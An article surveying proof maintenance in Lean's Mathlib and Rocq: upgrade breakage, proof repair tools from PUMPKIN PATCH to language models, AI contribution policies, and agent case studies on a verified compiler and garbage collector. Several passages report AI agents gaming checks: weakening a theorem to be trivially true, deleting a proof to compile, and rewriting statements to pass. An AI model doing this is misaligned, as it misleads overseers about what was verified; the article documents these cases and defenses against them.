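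The volunteers kept up this pace partly by postponing problems. Where a faithful translation was impossible, they wrote a workaround and explained it in a "porting note". By the end of the port, Mathlib contained well over 5,000 of these notes, about one for every 200 lines. Pietro Monticone sorted them in early 2024, and three of the maintainers dealt with more than two thirds of them in the first quarter of 2025. Many had become unnecessary because Lean 4 had since gained the missing features. About 1,500 remained in mid-2025, two years after the port.

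Lean now has a new version every month. To avoid another repair on that scale, Mathlib's maintainers keep a copy of the library that follows Lean's nightly test versions, and fix problems there as they appear. They mark awkward fixes with a comment, so Lean's developers can also see that a change caused trouble. If a problem has no simple solution, the maintainers can restore the old behaviour with a compatibility setting and return to the problem later.

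### Projects outside the library

All of this work covers code inside Mathlib. Many large formalisations are in separate repositories, and their authors have to keep them up to date.

Tao raised the subject after trying to upgrade the Equational Theories Project, a large collaboration to determine which algebraic laws imply which others. He found that upgrading a large project more than a month out of date was "surprisingly painful". He used the term "Lean proof rot" for the way an unmaintained project grows steadily less compatible with Mathlib. Rothgang estimated that a script could do 80% of the work of an upgrade, mainly replacing old names and correcting imports, and prototypes of such scripts exist. The rest of the work comes from changes that seldom repeat, so past upgrades offer little guidance.

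Lean Pool, a collection of projects that AI agents update together, provides some of the few figures on how often upgrades break code. *Lean Pool* (Ilin, 2026) reports how many projects failed to compile when the agents moved the unchanged code to a newer Lean and Mathlib. The suffix "rc" marks a preliminary release.

| Upgrade | Projects | Failed to compile |
|---|---|---|
| 4.30.0-rc2 to 4.31.0-rc1 | 59 | 44 (75%) |
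| 4.31.0-rc1 to 4.32.0-rc1 | 91 | 58 (64%) |
| 4.32.0-rc1 to 4.33.0-rc1 | 143 | 100 (70%) |
| 4.33.0-rc1 to 4.33.0-rc2 | 145 | 19 (13%) |
| 4.33.0-rc2 to 4.34.0-rc1 | 148 | 3 (2%) |
| 4.34.0-rc1 to 4.34.0 | 191 | 97 (51%) |

If failures in the first three upgrades were independent, only about 3% of projects would have needed no repair across all three. The real share is probably higher, since a short project that uses little of Mathlib may never break. A single error counts as a failure, so the figures measure how often projects need repair, but not how long the repairs take. Ilin also notes that AI produced nearly all of the paper after its first page, and these counts are in that part.

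Over longer periods, even finding the files can be difficult. Martens and colleagues found that several proofs from five to ten years ago no longer run as downloaded. They also looked at what became of the POPLmark Challenge, a 2005 effort to compare proof assistants on a common set of problems about programming languages. Its website is still online, but for some solutions it only links to their authors' pages, and some of those links are dead. Martens and colleagues don't say how many old proofs they tried, so it's unclear how often old proofs fail to run.

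Research conferences now do better at preserving files. Of 1,108 papers with published code or proofs at four major programming-language conferences between 2018 and 2025, 914 had them stored on Zenodo, a public research archive. Reviewers at these conferences often run a proof once, around the time of publication, and nobody has the job of running it again. Even if a stored proof still checks in its original Lean version, somebody has to update it before anyone can use its theorem with current Mathlib.

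The surest way to keep a formalized result working is to get it into Mathlib, where the maintainers will update it along with everything else. But new material has to be reviewed, and the reviewers already have a backlog. The maintainers also decline some subjects, partly because they would find it hard to maintain code outside their expertise. The Lean community suggests putting such work in a separate repository, as some contributors have done with combinatorial game theory. The people who write that project then have to maintain it themselves.

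### The Archive of Formal Proofs

Isabelle's users have a third option, the Archive of Formal Proofs, which accepts complete developments after peer review, much as a journal accepts papers. Its maintainers keep the entries working with each new Isabelle release. The archive was more than twice the size of Mathlib in 2025, though about half of its articles cover particular algorithms. Martens and colleagues regard it as a model for preserving proofs because it combines peer review with updates to old entries.

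An entry in the Archive can have its own definitions, even if another entry defines the same concept differently. This makes it easier to accept finished work but harder to combine results from different entries. The Archive's rules for old material are looser too. For example, it requires only new submissions to pass Isabelle's style linters. In Mathlib, a contributor has to fit a theorem to the shared definitions, and other people may later rename it, generalise it or replace its proof. The mathematics stays usable, but after ten years the text may differ greatly from what the contributor wrote.

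Isabelle's developers can also test automatically how a change to the proof assistant affects the projects that depend on it. In 2025 Lean had no equivalent, although the Lean FRO was planning one. Martens and colleagues criticize Mathlib's contributor guide for not mentioning archiving or compatibility with future versions. The criticism is a little unfair to Mathlib itself, which its maintainers update every month, but it applies to the many projects built on Mathlib. Rothgang describes Lean Pool as an "AFP for Lean" because, like the AFP, it accepts complete projects whose definitions may overlap or conflict.

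### Contributions written by AI

AI systems make it much easier to write a contribution but not to review one. Rothgang lists the resulting problems, including people who submit code they don't understand and people who pass a reviewer's questions to a language model and paste back the answers. Many of these people mean well, but Rothgang warns that dealing with them risks burning out the reviewers.

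The rules began with a chat discussion in September 2025, when Rothgang (2025) suggested in *policy proposal* that contributors should disclose their use of AI. He argued that people and AI systems make different mistakes, so a reviewer needs to know which kind to look for. One participant objected that only quality should matter, and that nobody asks whether a contributor had help from a friend. Bryan Gin-ge Chen, a maintainer, replied that he would hope to see a friend's help acknowledged too, and that knowing about AI use changes what feedback is worth giving. Another participant warned that people would lie if disclosure counted against a contribution.

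Rothgang drafted a policy that December and revised it in January 2026. Under the current rules, contributors may use AI but must say which tools they used and how. They must understand everything the AI wrote and be able to vouch for all the code they submit. They may not use AI to write comments on GitHub or the chat site. The Lean community also warns contributors that, as of March 2026, AI-written code still fell far short of Mathlib's standards for generality, maintainability and fit with the rest of the library. It says that contributing is counterproductive for someone unwilling to learn Lean, because it takes the maintainers more effort than it saves. In August 2026 Rothgang still thought AI-generated code was not good enough, and further changes to the policy were under discussion.

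Xie and colleagues tested whether AI could also review contributions, using past ones that had all compiled. The AI systems had to distinguish versions that maintainers accepted from versions that contributors later revised or that were never accepted. Codex, a coding agent running GPT-5.4, correctly identified 92% of the accepted versions but only 12% of the others. Its average across the two groups was 52%, compared with 50% for approving everything. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, returned a usable answer in only 56% of cases.

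Even an expert would not score 100% on the task, because an author may have revised a version for a trivial reason and the researchers withheld the reviewers' comments. Stronger models have since appeared. But an assistant that approves nearly everything can't shorten the queue, because the maintainers would still have to find the bad contributions themselves.

Some people doubt that the review queue is worth having. Ilin is concerned that strict human review holds Mathlib to linear growth while AI can produce formal mathematics much faster. Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin, who are both closely involved with Mathlib, have proposed a separate library called merely-true, with no human review. The blogger thequantummilkman writes in *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance* that it would accept anything that compiles without a `sorry` or an added axiom. At each upgrade, its managers would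 delete every file that no longer worked and leave AI agents to repair and restore them. The blogger would rather keep the broken theorems and mark their proofs as missing, since deletion could regularly remove large parts of the library.

Mathlib's maintainers see review as much of the library's purpose. Their stated aim is a library whose definitions and theorem statements experts have examined. If it grew faster without that review, each user would have to check the definitions and statements alone. Rothgang directs people who just want a large open collection of formal mathematics to Tau Ceti, an AI-written library that builds on Mathlib.

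## Proof repair tools, from PUMPKIN PATCH to language models

Mathlib's deprecation warnings work because whoever renames a lemma also records its new name. Most other changes leave no such record, so a maintainer has to compare the old and new code to work out what a broken proof needs. Proof repair tools try to automate part of that work. *Proof Repair* (Ringer, 2021) contrasts them with ordinary proof automation, which searches for a proof from scratch after every change, without using the slightly different version that used to work.

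The first proof repair tools analysed the old and new versions. Since 2023 many researchers have used language models instead, often on proofs that had never worked.

### Reusing one repair

PUMPKIN PATCH, built in 2018, is a plugin for Rocq (then called Coq). Ringer motivates it with the example of a change in version 8.7 to the function that converts integers to real numbers. The change broke 18 proofs in the standard library and many more in other people's projects. The developer who made the change wrote a lemma connecting the old definition to the new one, used it to fix most of the library's proofs, and made 12 further commits to repair a collection of outside projects. Everyone else had to work out the fix without knowing the lemma existed.

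PUMPKIN PATCH needs a person to repair one proof by hand. It compares that proof before and after the repair, and extracts a function that can help with other proofs broken by the same change. Suppose a theorem assumes $n \le m$ and $m \le p$, and somebody strengthens its conclusion:

$$\text{old: } n \le p + 1 \qquad\qquad \text{new: } n \le p$$

A script that applied the old theorem to prove $n \le p + 1$ now fails, because the new theorem has a different conclusion. PUMPKIN PATCH finds the missing link in four steps:

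1. It compares the two statements and infers that the patch must turn a proof of $n \le p$ into a proof of $n \le p + 1$.
2. It compares the two proof terms. The scripts are no help here, because they are identical and their tactics simply find different proofs. Both proofs use induction, starting from the case where $p$ equals $m$. In that case the new proof uses the assumption $n \le m$ directly, while the old one takes an extra step from $n \le m$ to $n \le m + 1$. This extra step is the candidate patch.
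3. The candidate applies only to $m$, so the tool generalises it to any number and then applies it to $p$.
4. Rocq checks that the result proves what the first step called for.

A maintainer can replace `apply old` with `apply patch. apply new.` in each broken script. A later extension can add the patch to a list of hints that Rocq tries automatically, but with the original prototype the maintainer has to do this by hand.

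Ringer wrote 50 pairs of proofs to find the tool's limits, and the tool produced patches for 33 of them, taking at most 48 milliseconds each. Ringer also replayed three changes to existing code. In one of them, CompCert's developers had rewritten the lower bound of a machine integer from $0 \le v$ to $-1 < v$. Ringer repaired one proof by hand, and the resulting patch fixed a second proof on which the tactic from the first repair had failed. Another change, to the definition of divisibility, had broken 46 proofs in the standard library, and a patch from one proof fixed another. The replays show that the method can work on real code, but not how often it would, because Ringer chose changes that the tool supported and describes only one further repaired proof for each.

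The prototype cannot handle a change that adds, removes or reorders a theorem's assumptions. It also cannot handle changes to the structure of a data type, which its successor addresses.

### Moving proofs to an equivalent data type

PUMPKIN Pi carries proofs from an old data type to a new one when the two are equivalent. Ringer, Porter and colleagues (2020), in *Proof Repair across Type Equivalences*, introduce it with a small change to lists. A list is either empty (`nil`) or an element placed in front of another list (`cons`). Suppose somebody swaps the order of these two constructors:

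```coq
(* old *)
Inductive list (A : Type) :=
| nil
| cons (head : A) (tail : list A).

(* new *)
Inductive list (A : Type) :=
| cons (head : A) (tail : list A)
| nil.
```

The lists are the same as before, but proofs about them can break. Rocq's `induction` tactic creates one goal for each constructor, in the order of the definition. If a script handles the empty list first, its commands for that case now run on the non-empty case. For example, this breaks a script proving that reversing two joined lists gives the same result as reversing each and joining them in the opposite order. Its six lines could go in 720 different orders, and even the right order fails unless the variable names in the `induction` commands also change places.

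Two types are equivalent if there are functions $f$ and $g$ that convert between them and undo each other:

$$g(f(a)) = a \qquad\qquad f(g(b)) = b$$

For a swap like this one, PUMPKIN Pi finds the functions and proves both equations by itself. The obvious way to use them would be to convert each new list to an old one, apply the old lemma, and convert the result back. But the project would then have to keep the old definition for ever. PUMPKIN Pi instead rewrites the proof term so that it no longer mentions the old type:

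1. It labels each constructor and induction case by its role, so `nil` becomes "the empty case" wherever it appears in the definition.
2. It replaces the old type with the new one, and the labels now refer to the new type's constructors.
3. It expands the labels, which puts the cases in their new order.
4. It translates the finished proof term back into a script that people can read and edit.

Rocq checks the new proof term, so a bug in the tool cannot make a false theorem pass. The suggested script sometimes needs adjusting by hand, but the proof term is usable in the meantime. One command repairs the standard library's entire list module.

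The two types may also be built quite differently. For example, unary numbers are built by repeatedly adding one to zero, while binary numbers are strings of digits. Rocq can confirm that $(n+1)+m = (n+m)+1$ for unary numbers just by computing, but for binary numbers it needs a lemma, and the user has to mark each place in a proof where the lemma is needed. With this extra work, the repair took about as long as doing it by hand.

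The time savings varied in the other trials too. The team had struggled for days with some proofs about vectors, which are lists whose type records their length, but finished them in hours with PUMPKIN Pi. An engineer at the company Galois used the tool while verifying an implementation of the TLS handshake, which sets up secure internet connections, and reported that learning it turned out to be worth the time. The tool saved no time when the team swapped two constructors in a small programming language, because the original scripts would have worked anyway.

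### Changes that are not equivalences

If somebody adds a constructor, the new type has values that the old one lacked, and no pair of functions can convert between them without loss. A user can get around this by describing the new type as the old one plus a difference:

$$\text{New} \simeq \text{Old} + \text{Diff}$$

PUMPKIN Pi then carries over the old cases, and a person supplies the new ones. Ringer and colleagues tried this on the same small programming language. It saved no time over an engineer's manual repair, and the repaired functions were inefficient. Similarly, when moving from ordinary lists to lists of a fixed length, a person has to prove that the lengths are right. *Proof Repair across Quotient Type Equivalences* (2023) extends the method to types in which several representations count as the same value, as 1/2 and 2/4 do for fractions.

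A stronger specification is a more basic obstacle to repair. In the sorting example from the first section, the old proof contains no argument about which items are in the output, so it cannot be converted into the new proof.

PUMPKIN PATCH can help with a non-equivalent change in one direction, from a stronger theorem to a weaker one. In its example, someone has already proved the stronger theorem, and the patch derives the weaker conclusion for the proofs that still need it. In the other direction, $n \le p + 1$ does not imply $n \le p$, so the patch would have to prove the stronger theorem again. The same limit would apply to seL4's reply capabilities, where much of the work was discovering which conditions no longer held.

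### Sisyphus and rewritten programs

Programmers often rewrite a function to make it faster without changing its specification. *Mostly Automated Proof Repair for Verified Libraries* (Gopinathan, Keoliya and Sergey, 2023) presents Sisyphus, a tool that repairs proofs after such changes. It was built for OCaml programs verified in Rocq (then called Coq).

The main difficulty is finding a new loop invariant, a statement that holds before and after each pass through a loop. In one example, a library function copies a sequence into an array. The old version fills the array from front to back, so its invariant is that the first positions hold the elements visited so far and the rest still hold a placeholder value. The updated version visits the elements in a different order, which makes that invariant false.

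Sisyphus looks for a replacement by running both versions on the same random input and recording the value of every variable after each statement. Points in the two versions where many values agree probably correspond. The tool then builds candidate invariants from expressions in the old proof, tests them on actual runs, and discards any that fail. The array example had about $6 \times 10^{11}$ possible combinations, but the tool finished in 58 seconds by testing different parts of the invariant separately. It then writes a proof around the surviving invariant, tries to prove the remaining conditions, and leaves a person to prove any it can't.

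The test set had 14 programs. Ten came from OCaml libraries, although the researchers wrote the updated versions of two of these. Sisyphus found a valid invariant for each of the 14. It proved 23 of the 46 remaining conditions, and people proved the other 23. Only four programs needed no human work.

The human work took about an hour and a half in total, and at most 18 minutes for any one program. Writing the original proofs had taken about 13 hours. Nobody timed an expert adapting the old proofs by hand, which would also have been faster than starting from scratch, so this comparison probably overstates how much time the tool saves.

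Sisyphus can only build invariants from functions that appear in the old proof. Gopinathan and colleagues give the example of an array function that copies its input in batches. Its invariant needs a function that flattens a list of lists, and no such function appears in the old proof, so the repair fails completely.

### Examples of real repairs are scarce

A language model could learn to repair proofs from past examples, but libraries keep only the finished proofs, not the broken versions in between. For *Proof Repair Infrastructure for Supervised Models* (2023), Reichel, Henderson and colleagues searched the histories of open-source Rocq projects and matched old versions of definitions and proofs with new ones. They describe this as a major undertaking that exposed gaps in existing infrastructure. The first sample, *PRISM Proof Repair Dataset* (2023), has about 200 unique changes.

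For Lean, Huajian Xin described the benchmark APE-Bench I in the 2025 discussion that Tao started. Its tasks are single-file edits taken from Mathlib's history. Many resemble the repairs that follow an upgrade, but the benchmark did not specifically target upgrades. Research projects would be a natural source of harder examples, but each depends on a particular version of Lean and Mathlib and breaks when that version changes. *Lean Refactor* (2026) therefore uses self-contained competition problems to test how well proofs carry over between versions.

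Most of the learned systems use either a model's own failed drafts or correct proofs that researchers have damaged on purpose. Repairing these is a different task from repairing a proof after an upgrade. A proof broken by an upgrade is known to have worked in the old version, and comparing the versions can show what changed. A failed draft may be based on a mistaken idea, but the library it was written for has not changed. A success rate on drafts is therefore weak evidence of how a system would handle an upgrade.

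### Language models and error messages

*Baldur* (2023) was an early result on repairing failed drafts. It used one language model, fine-tuned on existing proofs, to write a whole proof at once, and a second fine-tuned model to try to repair the proofs that failed. Together they proved more theorems than the first model alone. The broken proofs were all the first model's own attempts, not proofs broken by a change to a library.

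Later systems for Rocq also repair drafts. *Proof Automation with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that language models tend to get the overall structure of a proof right and the details wrong. Its system, PALM, therefore corrects common mistakes with fixed rules. If a proof cites a lemma that doesn't exist, PALM tries other names one by one until Rocq accepts the command. The same rule might repair a proof after somebody renames a lemma. *Adaptive Proof Refinement with LLM-Guided Strategy Selection* (2025) has a language model choose how to refine each failed proof.

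In *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026) built a much larger training set, APRIL, by turning 39,492 correct Lean proofs into 260,125 broken ones. They made about 60% of these by replacing one lemma with a related lemma that didn't quite fit. In others, they swapped a tactic for a similar one. They also deleted one or more lines from proofs, had a language model fill the gap, and kept the results that failed. Each example pairs the broken proof with Lean's error message, the goal at the point of the error and the correct proof.

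They trained three small models on this material and tested them on 1,835 broken proofs held out from training. Each model had one attempt per proof. The last two columns show the results for proofs in which a language model had filled in a single line.

| Model | All errors, before training | All errors, after | Model-written line, before | Model-written line, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 1.1% | 27.4% | 2.5% | 16.0% |
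| Kimina, 8 billion | 11.1% | 31.9% | 14.5% | 18.5% |
| Goedel, 8 billion | 15.5% | 34.6% | 20.0% | 18.5% |

Without this training, a Goedel model with 32 billion parameters repaired 26.8%, slightly less than the smallest trained model, which is one-eighth its size. However, the larger trained models improved mainly on the artificial errors. On lines written by a language model, the trained Goedel model did no better than before. Much of the improvement may have come from learning to undo the researchers' own substitutions.

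Replacing a lemma with a closely related one resembles one effect of an upgrade, after which a familiar name may refer to a slightly different statement. But every test proof used the same version of Lean, and the right lemma was still available under its usual name.

*Fix, Not Just Resample* (2026) describes a system that repairs tactics while the search for a proof is still running. If Lean rejects a tactic, the system tries to fix it a limited number of times before giving up. APRIL and PALM both start from a complete failed proof.

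*BlueprintRepair* (Khrulev, 2026) fixes faults in the plan of a proof. This plan, called a blueprint, lists the lemmas that the proof will need and records which lemmas depend on which. Khrulev wrote correct blueprints for 141 competition problems and created 142 faulty versions, for example by removing a necessary assumption or making a lemma too strong to be true. A language model then repairs the blueprint by choosing from ten operations, such as adding a dependency or splitting a lemma in two. No operation can change the main theorem. Lean checks every change, and the system also rejects a repair if a proof uses a lemma that the blueprint doesn't list as a dependency.

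DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with no special training, repaired 104 of the 142 blueprints. It fixed 79 of the 91 with a single wrong statement, lemma or link, but only 16 of the 39 that had a sound plan but lacked a proof. It repaired 109 when it could edit the file's text freely, and 104 when it rewrote the whole file. Khrulev introduced all the faults deliberately, so the results don't measure how often they occur in practice.

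### Protecting the statement during a repair

A system that can edit theorem statements may get a proof to pass by changing what it proves. This happened in Khrulev's tests, where 12 of the model's whole-file rewrites no longer contained the original theorem. A check on the theorem's statement rejected all 12.

Such a check could still miss a changed definition, like `double n := 0` in the first section. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by storing each reviewer's decision about a statement with fingerprints of the statement and the definitions it depends on. If any of these change, the statement goes back for review. A project can also pin a statement so that the tool blocks any patch that changes it, whether written by a person or an AI agent.

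Che and colleagues tested ProofPatch on 229 pairs of consecutive Mathlib revisions. It sent 118 of 12,898 made-up review decisions (less than 1%) back for another look. At that rate, reviewers would have little to recheck after a typical revision, but they would still have to judge each statement correctly the first time.

### Automating version bumps

When Tao asked about automation in May 2025, moving a proof to a slightly newer version of Mathlib looked like "the lowest hanging fruit" among hard formalisation tasks. Participants in the discussion favoured two different approaches.

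Some wanted anyone who makes a breaking change to also write a migration rule for updating old code. For example, if `simp` stopped calling a procedure named `decide` by default, the rule would replace `simp` with `simp +decide` in older files. Baanen and colleagues write that Lean's programming facilities make such rules possible in principle for almost any change. Mario Carneiro had sketched a tool, leanup, that would choose the right rules for moving a project from its current version to the one its maintainers want. But its repository was still empty at the time, and it would depend on contributors writing a rule for every breaking change.

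Others expected AI agents to do the job. Oliver Nash thought a useful tool needed no new research, only somebody motivated to build it. Shreyas Srinivas disagreed, and worried that AI might replace whole proofs when a few systematic edits would be enough. Kevin Buzzard suggested training a model on Mathlib's own upgrades. Nash doubted there were enough upgrades for such a model to beat a general-purpose agent. Kim Morrison suggested including a few upgrades in the agent's instructions instead.

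Lean Pool, the AI-maintained archive from the previous section, now uses agents to upgrade its projects. When a new version of Lean or Mathlib appears, an automated process rebuilds every project unchanged and assigns each one that fails to a repair agent. It then combines the agents' patches for review, and the maintainers oversee what goes into the archive. Tau Ceti's AI workers also update its Mathlib version and repair what breaks.

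The move to Lean 4.34.0 broke about half of Lean Pool's projects. Ilin reports that the whole archive eventually built again and passed its checks. This result is more informative for a library maintainer than the results on drafts or damaged proofs, because real changes to Lean and Mathlib caused the failures.

After the agents' first round of repairs, the projects needed further changes, including updates to supporting code, before the whole archive would build together. Ilin estimates effort from the size of the source changes, so it is hard to tell how many hours the maintainers spent. Ilin also does not compare the agents with a simple script. If Rothgang's estimate that a script could do most of an upgrade holds for Lean Pool, many of the agents' repairs may have been routine renamings.

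### Repairing a proof or writing a new one

As AI systems get better at proving theorems, a maintainer could delete a broken proof and ask for another. Dafny's solver does something similar whenever somebody rechecks a program. A new proof needs only the theorem statement and the current library, so nobody has to understand why the old one failed.

Repairing a proof usually takes less work than rewriting it if the damage is small. Adding one name to a command fixed most of the broken AI-written proofs that Mandiga and Li tried to repair. BlueprintRepair compares the effort more directly, because the same model tried to fix the same 142 faults in three ways.

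| | Ten fixed operations | Free text edits | Rewriting the whole file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 104 | 109 | 104 |
| Repaired with at most 10,000 output tokens each | 103 | 90 | 87 |
| Cost per repair, relative to fixed operations | 1 | 1.30 | 2.06 |
| Repaired by Qwen3.6-Flash | 84 | 88 | 84 |
| Cost per repair with Qwen3.6-Flash | $0.027 | $0.062 | $0.085 |

Rewriting the whole file used two to three times as many tokens (short pieces of text, usually words or parts of words) per repair as the fixed operations, and did not repair more blueprints. The model could still see the broken file while rewriting it, so the test doesn't measure how many tokens it would take to start from nothing. Each blueprint had at most eight statements. In a longer file, token use would probably grow faster for rewriting than for a local edit, since the model would have to reproduce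 more text that was already correct.

The three methods also failed on different blueprints. Together they repaired 118 of the 142, and the most efficient way to reach that total was to apply the fixed operations first and the other methods to whatever remained. This suggests trying a small repair first and writing more from scratch only if that fails.

Wang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that revising a failed proof using Lean's error messages is 32 to 128 times more efficient than repeatedly generating independent proofs. However, *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes a language model that often introduced a new error when it fixed an old one.

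In *LeanMarathon* (2026), an agent repairing a faulty blueprint must keep every complete proof that still compiles, character for character. Lean checks whether a proof compiles, so the agent cannot discard a working proof in favor of another. The agent also may not edit part of a complete proof, so it has to replace the whole proof if it no longer compiles.

Cost per repair doesn't include the work of maintaining the proof afterward. A local repair keeps most of the old proof's structure, including the lemmas people chose to make later changes easier. A newly generated proof may also pass the checker but depend on details that the old proof avoided, as the AI system's 29-step proof for seL4 does.

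## AI agents at work on a verified compiler and garbage collector

Most of the language-model repairs in the previous section involved single proofs or short plans. In 2026, two researchers described AI agents that worked for days inside large Rocq developments built by people over years. In one project, an agent wrote a new proof for a compiler, using a finished human-written proof as a guide. In the other, an agent repaired the proofs of a garbage collector after a change to the program made a central assumption false. Each account covers a single project and comes from the expert who ran it, so neither shows how often such work succeeds.

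### A compiler proof with a human model

CertiRocq (formerly CertiCoq) is a verified compiler for programs written in Rocq's own language. Like CompCert, it consists of passes with separate proofs. One early pass has two versions. The first puts a program into continuation-passing style (CPS), in which each function receives an extra argument representing the rest of the computation. The second puts it into administrative normal form (ANF), which gives every intermediate result a name. In ANF, `f (g x)` becomes:

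```
let a = g x in
let b = f a in
b
```

Human experts spent several months proving the CPS version correct and published the proof in 2021. One of them, Zoe Paraskevopoulou, later tried to prove the ANF version correct by hand but set the proof aside because it was too complex and time-consuming. In February 2026, she gave the task to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.6.

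*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* describes the method the agent could take from the 2021 human proof for CPS. A simple simulation proof, as in CompCert, fails for CPS because the translation adds steps, so the source and translated programs no longer match exactly. The human proof instead uses a logical relation, in which two programs are related if, whenever the first produces a result, the second produces a related result. This relation allows small differences in form, and the same method suits ANF.

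The agent began with Paraskevopoulou's abandoned draft of about 1,200 lines, but soon kept repeating the same failed attempts. It started over, following the structure of the CPS proof. It wrote the theorem statements and a skeleton with 13 cases, marking each missing step with `admit`, Rocq's counterpart to Lean's `sorry`. Its first version of the main theorem left out the code that runs after the translated expression. The proof needs that code to combine cases, and the agent corrected the theorem when Paraskevopoulou pointed out the omission.

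The work took about 96 hours over five days. The finished files have 7,783 lines, compared with 5,294 for CPS. Elsewhere, Paraskevopoulou gives the totals as about 6,000 and 4,200. The AI-written proof is more than 40% longer by either count.

Paraskevopoulou sent the agent 114 prompts. The first started more than four hours of unattended work, and many of the others contained only the next task or an instruction to continue. A few supplied mathematical ideas. For example, in one case of the proof, a list of variable names could contain repeats, and Paraskevopoulou suggested proving that repeated names always stand for equal values.

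The agent did worst on the file that was conceptually simplest and closest to its CPS counterpart. It copied the whole CPS proof and tried to fix the errors one at a time, which took 132 compilations. Paraskevopoulou then corrected two commands by hand, the only direct human edits to the proof. Nobody recorded how many hours the supervision took. The months spent on the CPS proof also included inventing the method, so comparing them with 96 hours overstates the gain.

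### A weakened theorem and a false assumption

The CPS proof also covers programs that run for ever. CertiRocq's language definitions give each program a supply of fuel, which it uses up as it runs. A program that never stops will run out however much fuel it starts with. The CPS theorem has this form:

$$\text{source runs out with fuel } f \;\Longrightarrow\; \text{translation runs out with some fuel } f' \ge f$$

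Since $f$ can be as large as one likes, a source program that never stops must have a translation that never stops.

For ANF, the condition $f' \ge f$ can fail because the translated program may take fewer steps. For example, applying one variable to another takes three steps in the source language and two after translation. The agent removed the condition from the theorem and set $f'$ to zero instead of reporting this problem. Every program runs out of fuel if it starts with none, so the new statement was trivially true and guaranteed nothing about programs that run forever.

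The change was noticed only during work on the top-level theorem. When Paraskevopoulou asked about the problem, the agent explained it and gave a counterexample but could not find a fix. The theorem in the report therefore covers only programs that terminate. In *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*, Paraskevopoulou (2026) describes later using agents to extend the proof to programs that run for ever and to a richer source language, though "not without frustration".

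The second failure involved the last two `admit`s in the main proof. Both rested on the agent's assumption that certain result variables always have different names. They can have the same name because translating a variable just returns its existing name, so an expression that uses a variable twice can produce the same result name twice. Once the agent understood the problem, it handled equal names as a separate case and proved that the translated code still gave consistent results.

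The false assumption was easier to catch because the agent couldn't finish a proof that depended on it, and the `admit`s marked the gap. The weakened theorem had a complete proof, so a search for unproved steps would have found nothing. In another incident, the agent made a file compile by deleting the proof it was supposed to fix, and Paraskevopoulou had to tell it to restore it.

### Why mutable references broke the garbage collector's proof

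A garbage collector frees memory that a program no longer needs. CertiGC is a collector written in C, with a correctness proof in Rocq. It groups objects into generations by age and can collect a young generation without searching the older ones, which saves time because most objects are needed only briefly. To collect a generation, it copies the objects still in use into an older generation and discards the rest. It finds the objects still in use by following pointers from the program's roots (the places where the program itself keeps pointers) and then from the objects it has just copied.

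This method misses any object whose only pointer is in an older object that the collector doesn't search. That couldn't happen in the original version, because a program couldn't change an object's pointers after creating it. Objects could therefore point only to older objects, and the proof relied on this invariant.

Mutable references let a program change an object after creating it. Suppose the program changes field $k$ of an old object $x$ to point to a new object $y$. If nothing else points to $y$, the original collector would discard $y$ while the program still needed it. The extended collector therefore keeps a remembered set for each generation, which lists the fields in older objects that point into that generation, and treats those fields as additional roots.

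Write $g(x)$ for the generation of $x$, with larger numbers for older generations, and $R_i$ for the remembered set of generation $i$. For every pointer from field $k$ of $x$ to $y$, the old and new invariants require:

$$\text{old: } g(x) \le g(y) \qquad\qquad \text{new: } g(x) > g(y) \Rightarrow (x,k) \in R_{g(y)}$$

Wang (2026), in *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs*, points out that keeping the old invariant would have made the proof easier. But the proof would then have excluded the situation the extension was meant to handle.

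### What people wrote and what the agent completed

Much of the extension existed before the agent started. Between November 2024 and March 2026, people wrote the data structures for remembered sets, worked on the specification of the code that records updates, and verified the function that processes remembered sets during a collection. There were also already proofs for the functions that copy objects, follow roots and scan copied objects.

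From 22 April to 3 May 2026, Wang used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to repair three further proofs:

1. The proof of the C function that collects one generation had to account for the new step that processes the remembered set.
2. The proof of the loop that runs the whole collection had to maintain the new invariant. After collecting a generation, the collector empties its remembered set, so Codex had to prove that every remaining pointer from an older to a younger object was still recorded.
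3. The mathematical proof had to show again that collection preserves the program's data, meaning that the objects reachable from the roots form the same graph before and after. Codex proved this with the remembered fields added to the roots, then narrowed the result to the ordinary roots.

Codex also proposed the new invariant and wrote its first formal definition. Wang had to decide whether it was the right condition for this collector or just a convenient one for the proof.

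Codex could add or change lemmas freely, but it had to discuss new or changed definitions with Wang. It could not add a precondition to a C function's specification without evidence that the code needed it. Wang kept remembered sets out of the main theorem's conclusion because they are the collector's internal records, and users care only that their data survives.

Rocq accepted the main theorem on 29 April. A check on 1 May tested whether the C specification guaranteed everything the theorem assumed. It revealed that the old invariant was still one of the specification's preconditions and had spread from there into the loop invariant and the conditions for collecting each generation. People had put it in the specification for the original collector, where it was correct. Because of it, the C proof did not cover memory in which an older object pointed to a younger one. Codex and Wang replaced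 it with the new invariant, removed other leftovers and merged the work on 3 May.

### Adapting a proof compared with repairing one

| | Compiler pass | Garbage collector |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Claude Code | Codex |
| Main task | new proof based on a human one | repair after an invariant became false |
| Human prompts | 114 | 415 |
| Active hours | 62.6 | 59.3 |
| Tool calls by the agent | 6,538 | 13,305 |
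| Lines | 7,783 in the finished proof | 13,340 added, 3,557 removed |

Both projects excluded gaps of more than 30 minutes when counting active hours. The compiler agent received about two prompts per active hour and the garbage collector agent seven. Wang cautions against reading the garbage collector figures as a measure of labour. The repository history doesn't separate Codex's edits from manual ones, and many of the detailed counts overlap. For example, a single build command can count as a shell command, a build and a proof check. The number of prompts also depends on the model and on how closely the person likes to supervise, so the garbage collector work was not necessarily three or four times harder.

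Still, there is a similar pattern within the compiler project, where the agents needed the least help when they had the argument of a human proof to follow. Of the project's 114 prompts, 50 came on the last day, and most of those concerned programs that run forever, for which the CPS method no longer worked.

The agents were also good at repairing proofs once somebody had settled the new invariant. Much of the work on the garbage collector was proving that one operation after another preserved this invariant, which is tedious for people but easy for Rocq to check. Deciding what the invariant should be took more human judgement, even when an agent made the first suggestion.

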